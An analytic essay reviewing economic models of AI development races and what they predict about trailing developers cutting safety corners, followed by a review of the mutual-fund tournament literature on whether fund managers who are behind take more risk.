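A simplified version with invented numbers shows how enmity affects the decision to deploy. Suppose the trailing state is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing and then losing. If a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e, the expected harm is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.6e from deploying, so the state deploys if e is above 0.25. If weaker technology cuts its chance of winning to 5% and the chance of disaster stays at 10%, it deploys only if e is above 0.67. With no chance of winning, it never deploys.

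In the full model, the trailing state may catch up while it waits. This makes waiting more attractive, but the result has the same form. Under the conditions of the main proposition, the trailing state deploys if hostility (e) times the chance that using its weaker technology ends the game is above a threshold. High hostility can therefore make up for weak technology, and stronger technology for low hostility, but only to some extent.

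When hostility is low, the trailing state can be the first to hold back. In one set of calculations with e at 0.3, both states deployed their most powerful versions when the chance of disaster per attempt was below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state could wait while the leader used only its safer version. Above 20%, the leader could wait too. These figures describe the safest of the possible outcomes, and real rivals might fail to settle on it.

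In the model, the shared risk can also fall when the trailing state catches up. At level 1, the state can compete only by using the best technology it has, which it barely understands, but at level 2 it can build something equally powerful with a margin of safety. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's illustrative numbers, the chance of disaster per attempt is 11% for a state working at its limit and 1% for a state working one level below its limit. If the trailing state was already deploying, catching up makes each of its attempts far safer. If it was waiting, catching up gives it a reason to start deploying, and the shared risk rises.

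They compare the contestants to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck don't want to risk disqualification, and runners far behind have given up. The ones in between are tempted to cut across the grass. This is also a hump, but in the earlier calculation tied developers took the shortcut too.

The result still holds when the model is changed so that a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, or so that there are three or more states. With three, the safest arrangement is sometimes one in which two states lead and one trails.

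### How far companies resemble hostile states

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe see similar dynamics in business. They say Meta, for example, tried to protect its falling market share by knowingly using algorithms that promoted posts likely to provoke anger.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also note that enmity, e, is equally a measure of how desperate a player is to win. For a company, e is better understood as the share of what it has that it would lose if it lost the race. That share is low for Google, which would still have its advertising business, and higher for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose valuations depend on selling the best models. The model gives both players the same e, so it doesn't cover a race between a company that is desperate to win and one that isn't.

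Other differences between states and companies strengthen the conclusion in some ways and weaken it in others. The states' contest ends with a single victory, while a company that loses one round can release another model three months later, so it has less need to gamble. But waiting does not slow the states' progress, since their knowledge grows at the same rate whatever they do. A company that waits loses customers and therefore money for further research. It may also not know how far behind it is, whereas the states in the model see each other's knowledge.

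The least safe assumption to carry over is that a disaster is always worse than losing. If a company would go bankrupt in either case, limited liability makes the two outcomes equally bad for its owners. Then e is effectively 1, and the trailing company gambles if it has any chance of winning.

### Developers with little to lose

Each reason for restraint depends on the developer having something to protect or bills it can't pay. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the trailing firm quits because two firms can't both expect a profit from staying in. If they could, each would stay in whatever the other did. A government or wealthy parent company that covers the cost of research can also keep a developer in the race long after it would otherwise have quit.

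A developer with no reputation also has no fixed loss to fear, so it falls in the first column of the table, where the accepted risk keeps rising the further behind a developer falls. An AI scandal could hurt Amazon's shops and cloud business, whereas a startup equally far behind, with patient investors and few customers, has no such business to damage.

The prospect of a large loss restrains a developer only if holding back would spare it that loss. This is the main point of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence. If a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, each side expects to suffer it whichever of them deploys first, so the danger doesn't affect the decision. Fear of lawsuits and lost customers restrains a company because it can avoid them by being careful, but fear of a shared catastrophe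 restrains it much less if its managers believe a rival will create the danger anyway.

But the startup's incentive is small. When it is three s behind and faces no fixed loss, the shortcut raises its chance of winning from 0.13% to 0.23%. A modest fine or the loss of one large customer could outweigh that gain. Without such a loss, the startup would expose the public to a 10% chance of an accident to raise its own chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points.

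## The argument that competition presses on every developer

The arguments for gambling and for restraint both start from a developer's position in the race. Other researchers have modelled races that push every developer to cut corners. In these models, danger depends mainly on how many rivals there are, how much a small lead is worth and how risky the technology is. The models differ on whether a careless developer that is behind adds to the total danger.

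### Skill, safety and the number of rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

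A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. As in the model of hostile states, e stands for enmity, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so if μ is 4, skill usually decides the race, and if μ is 0.5, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. With e at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

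| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Disaster is less likely when skill counts for more (a higher μ) or enmity between teams (e) is lower, and usually more likely when more teams compete. With two teams that know each other's skill and μ at 2, halving e cuts the probability of disaster from 42% to 23%. Disaster is also more likely when teams know the skill levels, because a team without that knowledge can't tell whether it is weak enough to need to take a risk or whether a rival is close.

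Extra teams can also make the race safer. When μ is 6, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the probability of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a group of five nearly always includes a strong team, which wins.

In this model, weaker teams do take fewer precautions when each team knows only its own skill. With three teams, e = 1 and μ ≤ 3, each team's safety is a third of its skill. But the most skilled team always wins, so the weaker teams' recklessness has no consequences. An observer who compared the teams would correctly conclude that the trailing ones were more reckless, but would learn very little about the danger.

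When everyone knows everyone's skill, a close second team pushes the leader to lower its safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 in skill and e is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2. That would give the second team a working AI almost 20% of the time, which is better than losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

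### Splitting resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

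If there are enough firms, they race even though each expects a net loss from winning. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI can expect −2, so racing is better.

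Danger may also make people more impatient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites an argument by Growiec and Prettner that people who face a higher existential risk care less about the future and so invest less in reducing that risk.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are few enough firms that winning is worth having, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. If there are more firms than that, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting developers' computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms.

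These results depend on the number of firms and how much each can spend, and they hold even when no firm is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms in this model and in that of Armstrong and colleagues decide once and for all. Neither model can therefore show what a developer does when it falls behind partway through a race.

Competition does not always hurry firms. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market and pays for only part of any harm. Its release also shows its rival whether the technology is safe, because their systems tend to have the same flaws. When private tests are informative, both firms may release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. When private tests are poor, a firm may prefer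 to wait and learn from its rival's release. The two firms start out identical, so a firm in this model can end up behind because it was careful.

### Do more rivals make a race more dangerous?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology more competitive, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest limits any player chooses. A player with tighter limits than its least careful rival therefore loosens them to match, since doing so adds no risk. All players end up equally reckless, at a level set by the player that most wants to win.

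In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players and 2.6% with ten. If the contest is ten times as sensitive to a technological edge, the chances rise to 42% and 21%. A small edge is less likely to decide the result when there are more rivals, so each player gains less from loosening its limits, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for it.

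Gan's model of three labs includes a danger from each lab's own AI. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

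In Gan's calculations, two labs put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable, three labs put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. Gan assumes here that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as more join, but total danger still rose in every case Gan calculated. The assumption that each lab adds danger seems closer to the AI industry than Polborn's assumption, since each company trains and runs its own models and any of them could fail.

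Gan also differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on whether one developer can slow the race by itself. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one lab slows down a lot, its rivals slow only part of the way. If it slows down a little, they speed up when the prize is less than three times what each lab would have without it. A leader that slows down alone may therefore lose its place without making the race much safer.

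### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike those of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, lets firms react to each other throughout the race. Each of two firms chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold. A firm that develops at speed g stays level with it, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

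There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, depends only on how far that firm is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. A leader that stops advancing above the threshold is still dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

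Each unit of capability that a firm gains raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit that its rival gains lowers the firm's profit at a smaller rate, β. Development costs nothing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, and g, the capability growth a firm gives up per unit of time by pacing instead of racing, is 0.5. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per unit of time. If a leader paces while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1, because its rival's progress lowers its profit as much as before.

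Whether pacing is worth the cost depends on how much danger it avoids. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing from the threshold as a single constant rate, the effective hazard. There are three cases:

- **Below 0.5**, racing pays better than pacing even if both firms pace, so no such equilibrium keeps them pacing for good.
- **Between 0.5 and 1**, both would be better off pacing together, but neither gains by pacing against a rival that always races. Both racing and pacing are equilibria.
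- **Above 1**, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival always races, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium, and pacing is.

In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm always races, because progress raises its profit at no added risk. The leader chooses a point at or above the threshold and waits there until its rival or the threshold catches up. Once the firms are level, they pause if they are slightly above the threshold, then advance together as it rises. If they are far above it, both race, because waiting for the threshold would cost too much. So if safety research starts far behind, the firms may never slow down.

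The leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will start pacing when it catches up, the leader paces immediately and both stay safe. If the rival will keep racing, the leader races immediately, because racing is worth 0.3448 measured against its initial profit, 1.5% more than the 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up.

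In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lead never makes the leader more willing to pause. While the leader waits, the trailing firm's progress reduces the leader's profits, and a longer lead means a longer wait before the two can pace together. This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. In their model, a larger lead lets the leader be careful and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a leader that is cautious gives up its lead.

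Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, while hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain. But faster safety research cannot guarantee pacing, because racing is still an equilibrium at some levels of danger even if the threshold rises almost as fast as firms can develop.

### When a trailing developer's carelessness matters

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a careless trailing developer matters less than a slightly careless leader. If the leader is three units above the threshold and its rival is one unit above, the rival can advance two more units without raising the hazard, while any advance by the leader may raise it.

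If every developer's models are dangerous, a weaker model's smaller capacity for harm only partly offsets its developer's carelessness, and the total danger depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose the leader's models have a 2% chance of causing a disaster this year, and a trailing developer's have a 10% chance. If only the leader's models count, the total risk is 2%, and making the trailing developer perfectly safe would not reduce it. If either developer can cause the disaster independently, the total is 11.8%. Halving the leader's risk would then cut the total to 10.9%, while halving the trailing developer's would cut it to 6.9%.

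Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is most plausible for dangers that a better model can contain. For example, if a trailing developer's model started attacking computer networks, defenders might be able to use the leader's model to stop it. The assumption is much less plausible for accidents that can cause harm even when the developer is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mentions that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. Those pathogens could infect people whether or not the Soviet programme was ahead of its rivals.

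The model also gives both firms the same safety threshold, so a firm can be careless only by going too fast. In reality, a developer that skips tests or monitoring lowers its own threshold. If the leader's capability is 10 and its safeguards can handle 11, while a trailing developer's capability is 8 and its safeguards can handle 7, only the trailing developer is a source of danger.

Deliberate misuse doesn't require the best model either. Someone planning a cyberattack needs a model that is good enough and will help, and can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards among those that offer one. Suppose the leader's models become good enough in January and its safeguards stop 99% of attempts. A trailing developer's models become good enough in July, but its safeguards stop only 80%. From July, attackers can succeed 20% of the time by switching to the trailing developer, so the leader's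 stronger safeguards protect the public for six months. The danger from misuse therefore depends on the least careful developer whose models are good enough, much as in Polborn's model.

Publishing a model's weights makes this worse, because people can then remove its safeguards. Theft has a similar effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* notes that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government, and that anyone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself. A trailing developer with poor security could therefore let a dangerous model spread widely without intending to release it.

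A trailing developer can also add danger through its effect on the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that a capable but frustrated trailing state may push the leader into taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example shows how this could happen even if the trailing developer's own models are harmless. In it, the leader won't pause if it expects its rival to keep racing after catching up. The model has only two firms, so it understates the problem for a leader with several rivals, any of which might refuse to slow down.

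In 2026, developers near the front of the race publicly asked for a way out of it. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, soon supported the idea. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) covered OpenAI's appeal the same month. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be purely public-spirited, because rules that bind everyone free a firm from the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the Council's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

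A developer's position in the race is one reason it has those incentives to compete. A rule that stopped every developer would preserve the leader's advantage, so a trailing developer would have more reason to oppose it or cheat. If a rule stopped only the leader, the others could catch up, so the leader would have little reason to accept it unless it expected them to stop too.

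## What fund managers do when they are behind

In the models, whether a losing contestant gambles depends on things that are hard to observe in an AI company, such as how much an accident would harm it. Mutual funds are easier to study because thousands of them compete for the same investors, the contest ends on a known date, and anyone with a fund's daily returns can calculate how much they varied before and after June. The reward is also convex, as the theory requires. In US data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that new money increased the size of the top 5% of funds in each category by nearly 12% over the next year, and that inflows were concentrated in the top fifth.

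Economists have disagreed for almost 30 years about whether fund managers who are behind take more risk. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure that risk.

### The mid-year losers

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They divided each fund's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, in the second half of the year by its volatility in the first half. A fund whose volatility rose from 16% to 20% would score 1.25. Funds that were behind in the middle of the year had higher ratios than funds that were ahead. The gap widened as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance, as we would expect if managers were taking more risk to attract new money.

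These ratios only compare losers with winners, so if the losers' ratios are higher, the losers may have added risk or the winners may have cut it. According to a 2011 draft by Chen and colleagues, both groups in this study raised their risk, and the losers raised it more.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Busse wrote that, if anything, the results suggested the opposite.

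Daily returns give much more precise estimates of volatility than monthly returns, because half a year contains about 125 daily returns but only six monthly ones. If returns are independent, an estimate from six returns is typically off by about 30%, and one from 125 returns by about 6%.

Imprecision alone would make the comparison between losers and winners noisier without favouring either. Busse attributed the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to predict the next day's. If a fund's returns have a correlation of 0.1 from one day to the next, its gains and losses build up over a month instead of partly cancelling out, and it looks about 10% more volatile in monthly data than in daily data. If autocorrelation changes during the year, and changes more for losers than for winners, monthly data will show a shift in risk even if no manager changed strategy.

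In their 2011 draft, Chen and colleagues instead found that monthly data exaggerate reductions in risk, which would strengthen Brown and colleagues' result. *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* reports no consistent evidence of gambling among 422 British funds from 1989 to 2003.

### How sorting funds can create a false gamble

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argued that the usual tests can find gambling where there is none, because of a problem Schwarz called sorting bias. Sorting funds by their returns in the first half of the year also tends to sort them by their risk in that half. Volatility tends to return to normal after an unusual period (mean reversion), so it changes differently for winners and losers.

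Suppose 100 of 200 funds happen to have a volatility of 25% in the first half of the year and the other 100 have 15%. In the second half they all return to 20%, without any manager trying to change anything. The ratio of second-half to first-half volatility is then 0.80 for the more volatile funds and 1.33 for the less volatile ones. If the market rises in the first half, the more volatile funds gain more, and they might make up 70 of the 100 winners. If the market falls, they lose more, and they might make up 70 of the 100 losers.

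| Group | Volatile funds | Calm funds | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners after a rising first half | 70 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Losers after a rising first half | 30 | 70 | 1.17 |
| Winners after a falling first half | 30 | 70 | 1.17 |
| Losers after a falling first half | 70 | 30 | 0.96 |

When the stock market rose in the first half of the year, fund managers who were behind at mid-year seem to have taken more risk in the second half, and those who were ahead to have taken less. When the market fell, the pattern was reversed. A study that pools several years could therefore find almost any result, depending on how many of them were good years for the market.

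Karoui and Meier (2015) point out in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* that Schwarz's criticism applies to regressions as well as to tables that sort funds into groups. After correcting for sorting bias, Schwarz still found that funds behind at mid-year raised their risk in the second half, whether the market had risen or fallen.

### Risk compared with what?

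A manager who wants to overtake rivals needs a fund whose results differ from theirs, but the fund doesn't have to be volatile. Economists measure how much a fund differs with tracking error, the difference between its return and that of a benchmark such as a stock index.

Total volatility and tracking error can move in opposite directions. A fund that exactly copies an index with 20% volatility also has 20% volatility, and its tracking error is zero. If the manager moves half of the money into cash, the fund's volatility falls to 10%, but its tracking error (the standard deviation of the difference between its return and the index's) rises to 10%. The fund will beat the index if the market falls and trail it if the market rises, so the manager has taken a large risk with the fund's rank while reducing the risk to investors' money.

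Chen and Pennacchi (2009), in *Does Prior Performance Affect a Mutual Fund's Choice of Risk?*, modelled managers whose pay depends on their performance against a benchmark. Under some pay rules, a manager whose fund falls behind increases the volatility of its tracking error, the gap between its return and the benchmark's, but not necessarily the volatility of its total return. According to a 2011 draft by Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, Chen and Pennacchi's tests on real funds found that risk rose only when measured against the index.

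*Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) models a contest in which the winners have the more volatile funds. In the basic model, a very large number of managers each choose between a risky stock and a safe bond. They can't borrow to buy extra stock, and they can't bet on a fall in prices. Because investors reward the top funds so generously, each manager wants to be as far from the industry average as possible, in either direction.

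Suppose that the average fund started with $1 and still has $1 in June, half of it in the stock, and that the stock's return has a standard deviation of 20%. A winner has $1.10. If the winner puts it all in the stock, the fund holds 60 cents more of the stock than the average fund, and its gap from the average will have a standard deviation of 12 cents. If the winner buys only bonds, the fund holds 50 cents less of the stock than the average, and the standard deviation is 10 cents. The winner buys the stock because it gives the larger standard deviation. For a loser with 90 cents, the standard deviation would be 8 cents with the stock and 10 cents with bonds, so the loser buys bonds.

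Basak and Makarov therefore read Busse's result as consistent with a contest for rank. They may be right, but if the theory fits whether winners or losers have the more volatile funds, total volatility is a poor way to test it. Their result also depends on managers' attitudes to risk, since managers in the model who strongly dislike risk hardly react to their mid-year position.

A fund manager who raises tracking error is only trying to be different from rivals. An AI developer could do that by using an untried research method as easily as by releasing a model before its safety tests are finished, so evidence about fund managers can't show which kind of risk a trailing developer would take.

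### Pay against fear of dismissal

Fund managers want to keep their jobs as well as attract new investors, as *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* (Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, 2008) pointed out. A manager who is behind in June has a reason to add risk, because it could raise their pay, but also a reason to cut it, because they already have a real chance of being dismissed and a bad bet would make that more likely. Managers who are ahead have little to fear from dismissal either way.

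Kempf and colleagues argued that the state of the stock market determines which motive is stronger. When the market is rising, top-ranked funds attract a lot of money, and a manager who loses one job can easily find another. When it is falling, even the best funds attract little money, and fund companies close weak funds and dismiss their managers.

The study tested this on 18,924 fund-years (one fund in one year) from 1980 to 2003. It measured risk from the shares each fund owned rather than from the fund's returns. It took the shares a fund held in the second half of the year and calculated how volatile that portfolio would be if each share behaved as it had in the first half. If a manager keeps the same shares all year and they become twice as volatile in August, a measure based on returns will show that the fund's risk doubled. The measure based on holdings will show no change, because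 the manager kept the same portfolio.

Trailing managers added more risk than leaders in years when the market had risen by June, and less in the seven of the 24 years when it had fallen. In falling markets, the best-ranked managers raised their intended risk by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-ranked ones, about a tenth of the average fund's risk. The results were statistically significant in the expected direction in 17 of the 24 years and in the opposite direction in only one.

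For every extra 10 percentage points the market had gained by June, the worst-ranked managers added about one more percentage point of risk relative to the best-ranked ones. When Kempf and colleagues pooled all the years, the effect of rank was practically zero, because the two motives cancelled out.

This could explain why, according to Kempf and colleagues, losing funds in Brown and colleagues' study took more risk than winning ones from 1986 to 1991 but not from 1980 to 1985. The market was down at mid-year in 1982 and 1984 but not in any year from 1986 to 1991.

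Sorting bias is a rival explanation, however, because it also makes losing managers appear to take more risk after a rising first half and less after a falling one. Schwarz found that the market's direction stopped mattering once this bias was corrected. Using holdings removes only the part of the bias that comes from changes in the shares' volatility. Some bias remains from managers who happened to own an unusually risky portfolio in spring and went back to their normal one by autumn.

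Kempf and colleagues found that managers cut their risk when it had turned out higher than they intended. The difference between rising and falling markets remained after the study accounted for this, so sorting is less likely to explain the whole difference. The two papers still reach different conclusions about whether job fears stop trailing managers from taking more risk.

*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* (2011) also treats fear of dismissal as the main influence on managers, but reports a U-shaped pattern. Managers well ahead of or well behind their peers were more likely to increase their risk relative to those peers than managers in the middle. Those well ahead are unlikely to lose their jobs, while those well behind are likely to and may feel that caution won't help. The pattern was stronger for younger managers, who have more to fear from dismissal,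 and weaker in large fund companies.

Managers at the far end of the U differ from the developer in the earlier calculation, which became careful once it was far enough behind because it could lose something beyond the prize. Caution would protect that developer's existing business, but it won't protect a manager whose employer has already decided to replace anyone at the bottom of the table. An AI startup whose investors will withdraw unless it catches up is in much the same position as that manager, while a company with a profitable business elsewhere is not.

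### Leaders who protect a large lead

Chen and colleagues questioned the assumption, shared by most of this research, that trailing funds are the ones that change their behaviour. In their model, every manager takes as much risk as possible from January, so one who is behind in June cannot add more. Only a manager with a large lead has a reason to change.

They tested this with daily returns for 58,419 fund-years from 1999 to 2022. They treated each of 12 fund categories in each of 24 years as a separate contest, and compared the top and bottom fifths at the end of June with the funds in between. The top fifth reduced their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than the middle funds did. Surprisingly, the bottom fifth also reduced theirs more, by 0.34 points. The average fund had a volatility of 20%, so both differences are small.

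Nearly all of the leaders' reduction came from the funds with the largest leads. The changes below are in percentage points of annual volatility, compared with January to June and relative to the middle of the field:

| Rank in category so far that year | July to December | October to December | December only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% but not top 10% | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Top 10% but not top 5% | +0.01 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
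| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.27 |

A fund with a narrow lead does not change its risk, a fund far ahead cuts its risk by about a tenth, and funds with medium leads start to cut risk as the deadline approaches. This pattern fits the theory of lock-in, because a given lead is harder to overturn near the deadline. The results were similar when Chen and colleagues removed the effects of the overall market and well-known investment styles.

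Mean reversion could produce some of this too. Volatile funds are more likely than calm ones to finish near the top or the bottom. If the market is flat in the first half of the year, volatile funds in the earlier example of 200 funds would make up about 65% of both the top and bottom fifths but only 40% of the middle. When every fund's volatility returned to normal, both ends would seem to have cut their volatility by about 2.5 points relative to the middle, even though no manager had changed anything. The pattern would also be stronger for funds with bigger leads, since those are more often volatile.

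Chen and colleagues answered that, after removing market-wide risk, they had no reason to expect risky funds to be more common among leaders than among trailing funds. That is a good defence of the difference between those two groups, but not of the difference between either group and the funds in the middle. They also noted that the size of a lead affected risk more than the size of a deficit did, a difference that mean reversion alone would not explain.

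The difference between leading and trailing funds grew late in the year. In December, the top fifth cut volatility by 0.82 points more than the middle group, while the change in the bottom fifth was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mean reversion alone probably doesn't explain this difference. If mean reversion should have lowered volatility in both groups, trailing managers may have been adding risk to offset it, as Brown and colleagues proposed. But the leaders may instead have become more cautious, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from these figures.

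Chen and colleagues suggested that trailing managers cut their risk because they feared for their jobs. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the U shape, since the funds furthest behind in their data cut risk the most.

Their 2011 draft describes two situations in which trailing funds would take more risk partway through a contest. In one, the more skilled managers play safe at first, because their skill works like a head start, but have to gamble if less skilled rivals get ahead by luck. In the other, taking risks lowers a fund's average return, so managers avoid it until they are losing and time is short. Chen and colleagues compared this to a golfer who tries a difficult shot late in a tournament, even though it makes a bad score on the hole considerably more likely.

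Taking a shortcut on safety is more like the golfer's situation, because the shortcut has a downside that a developer would rather not accept until it is behind and running out of time.

### Rankings with no money attached

Fund managers who fall behind face lower pay, a weaker position in their company and some embarrassment at the same time. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) separated these motives through experiments with 432 students and 657 finance professionals who regularly made investment decisions at work.

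Kirchler and colleagues described the main experiment in detail in a 2016 draft, when 204 professionals had taken part. Each professional started with €90 and made eight investment decisions. Each time, they could put money into a safe asset that paid 1.5% or a risky one that paid 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could also borrow to put up to twice their balance into the risky asset. One in five received their final balance in cash.

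Some participants saw only their own results. Others were in groups of six and saw an anonymous ranking after every round, which didn't affect their pay. A third set competed for money. The top three in each group shared the whole group's balance, and the bottom three got nothing.

Professionals who saw no league table put an average of 88% of their money into the risky asset. With a table, the average rose to 104%, which meant borrowing to invest. Professionals in first place invested about 95% whether or not they could see the table. Those in the bottom half invested 116% to 120% when they could see it, around 30 percentage points more than people in the same position who didn't know their rank. Tying pay to rank raised the average to 111%, but this was not significantly different from the average with the table alone.

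Unlike the professionals, students did not change how much risk they took in response to a league table that did not affect their pay. When their pay depended on rank, students who were behind took more risk, as the professionals had. Kirchler and colleagues left open whether professionals learn to care about rank at work, choose the industry because they already do, or respond to customers who demand top performance.

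The risky asset paid more on average, so professionals who invested more in it were not making a bad bet. *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020) reports another experiment, in which the gamble and the safe choice had the same average payoff. In it, 805 American finance professionals chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. They were placed in groups of six, and a computer gave the members different starting balances, spaced $4.50 apart. The certain payment was too small to improve anyone's rank. A win could move someone up two ranks and a loss could move them down four, but the person in last place could not fall any lower.

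Some of these professionals were investing the money of real clients, who had agreed in writing to cover any losses. Professionals who were behind took about as much extra risk with clients' money as with their own. Making the client more visible didn't change this. There was tentative evidence that rank mattered less to professionals who received a flat payment.

This is the fund evidence closest to safety risk, because the clients bore the losses, not the managers. But the clients had volunteered for the risk, unlike people outside an AI company, and could lose only a few dollars. Neither experiment let a participant harm the whole group.

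Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) ranked participants in other ways, including by a financial literacy test and a task that required effort, and also found that lower-ranked people took more risk. The desire to outperform others may still be unusually strong in finance. Kirchler and colleagues surveyed 1,349 people and found that finance professionals cared more about this than academics or the general population did, and nearly as much as professional athletes. Only evidence about people who run AI companies could show whether they resemble the finance professionals or the students.

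### When trailing managers gamble

Being behind had a clear effect on risk-taking in the experiments, where nobody could lose a job, but the effect is weak and disputed in real funds, where managers can. This difference gives some support to Kempf and colleagues' explanation, although the participants also lacked the compliance rules and supervisors that limit what a fund manager can buy.

If that explanation is right, the AI industry in 2026 looks more like a rising stock market than a falling one. Investors are putting enormous sums into the leading developers, and an executive or researcher whose company fails could probably find another job quickly. Trailing developers would be more inclined to gamble now than after a collapse in funding. People who expect a funding crash to make developers reckless are thinking of a different mechanism, in which a company near failure takes long shots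 with its lenders' money. The behavior of fund managers is little evidence about that mechanism, because a fund doesn't go bankrupt when it ranks last.

The evidence also suggests that a narrow lead does not make funds more careful. Funds in the top 20% but outside the top 10% hardly changed their risk, even in December. This matches the model's prediction for a close contest, such as the one between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

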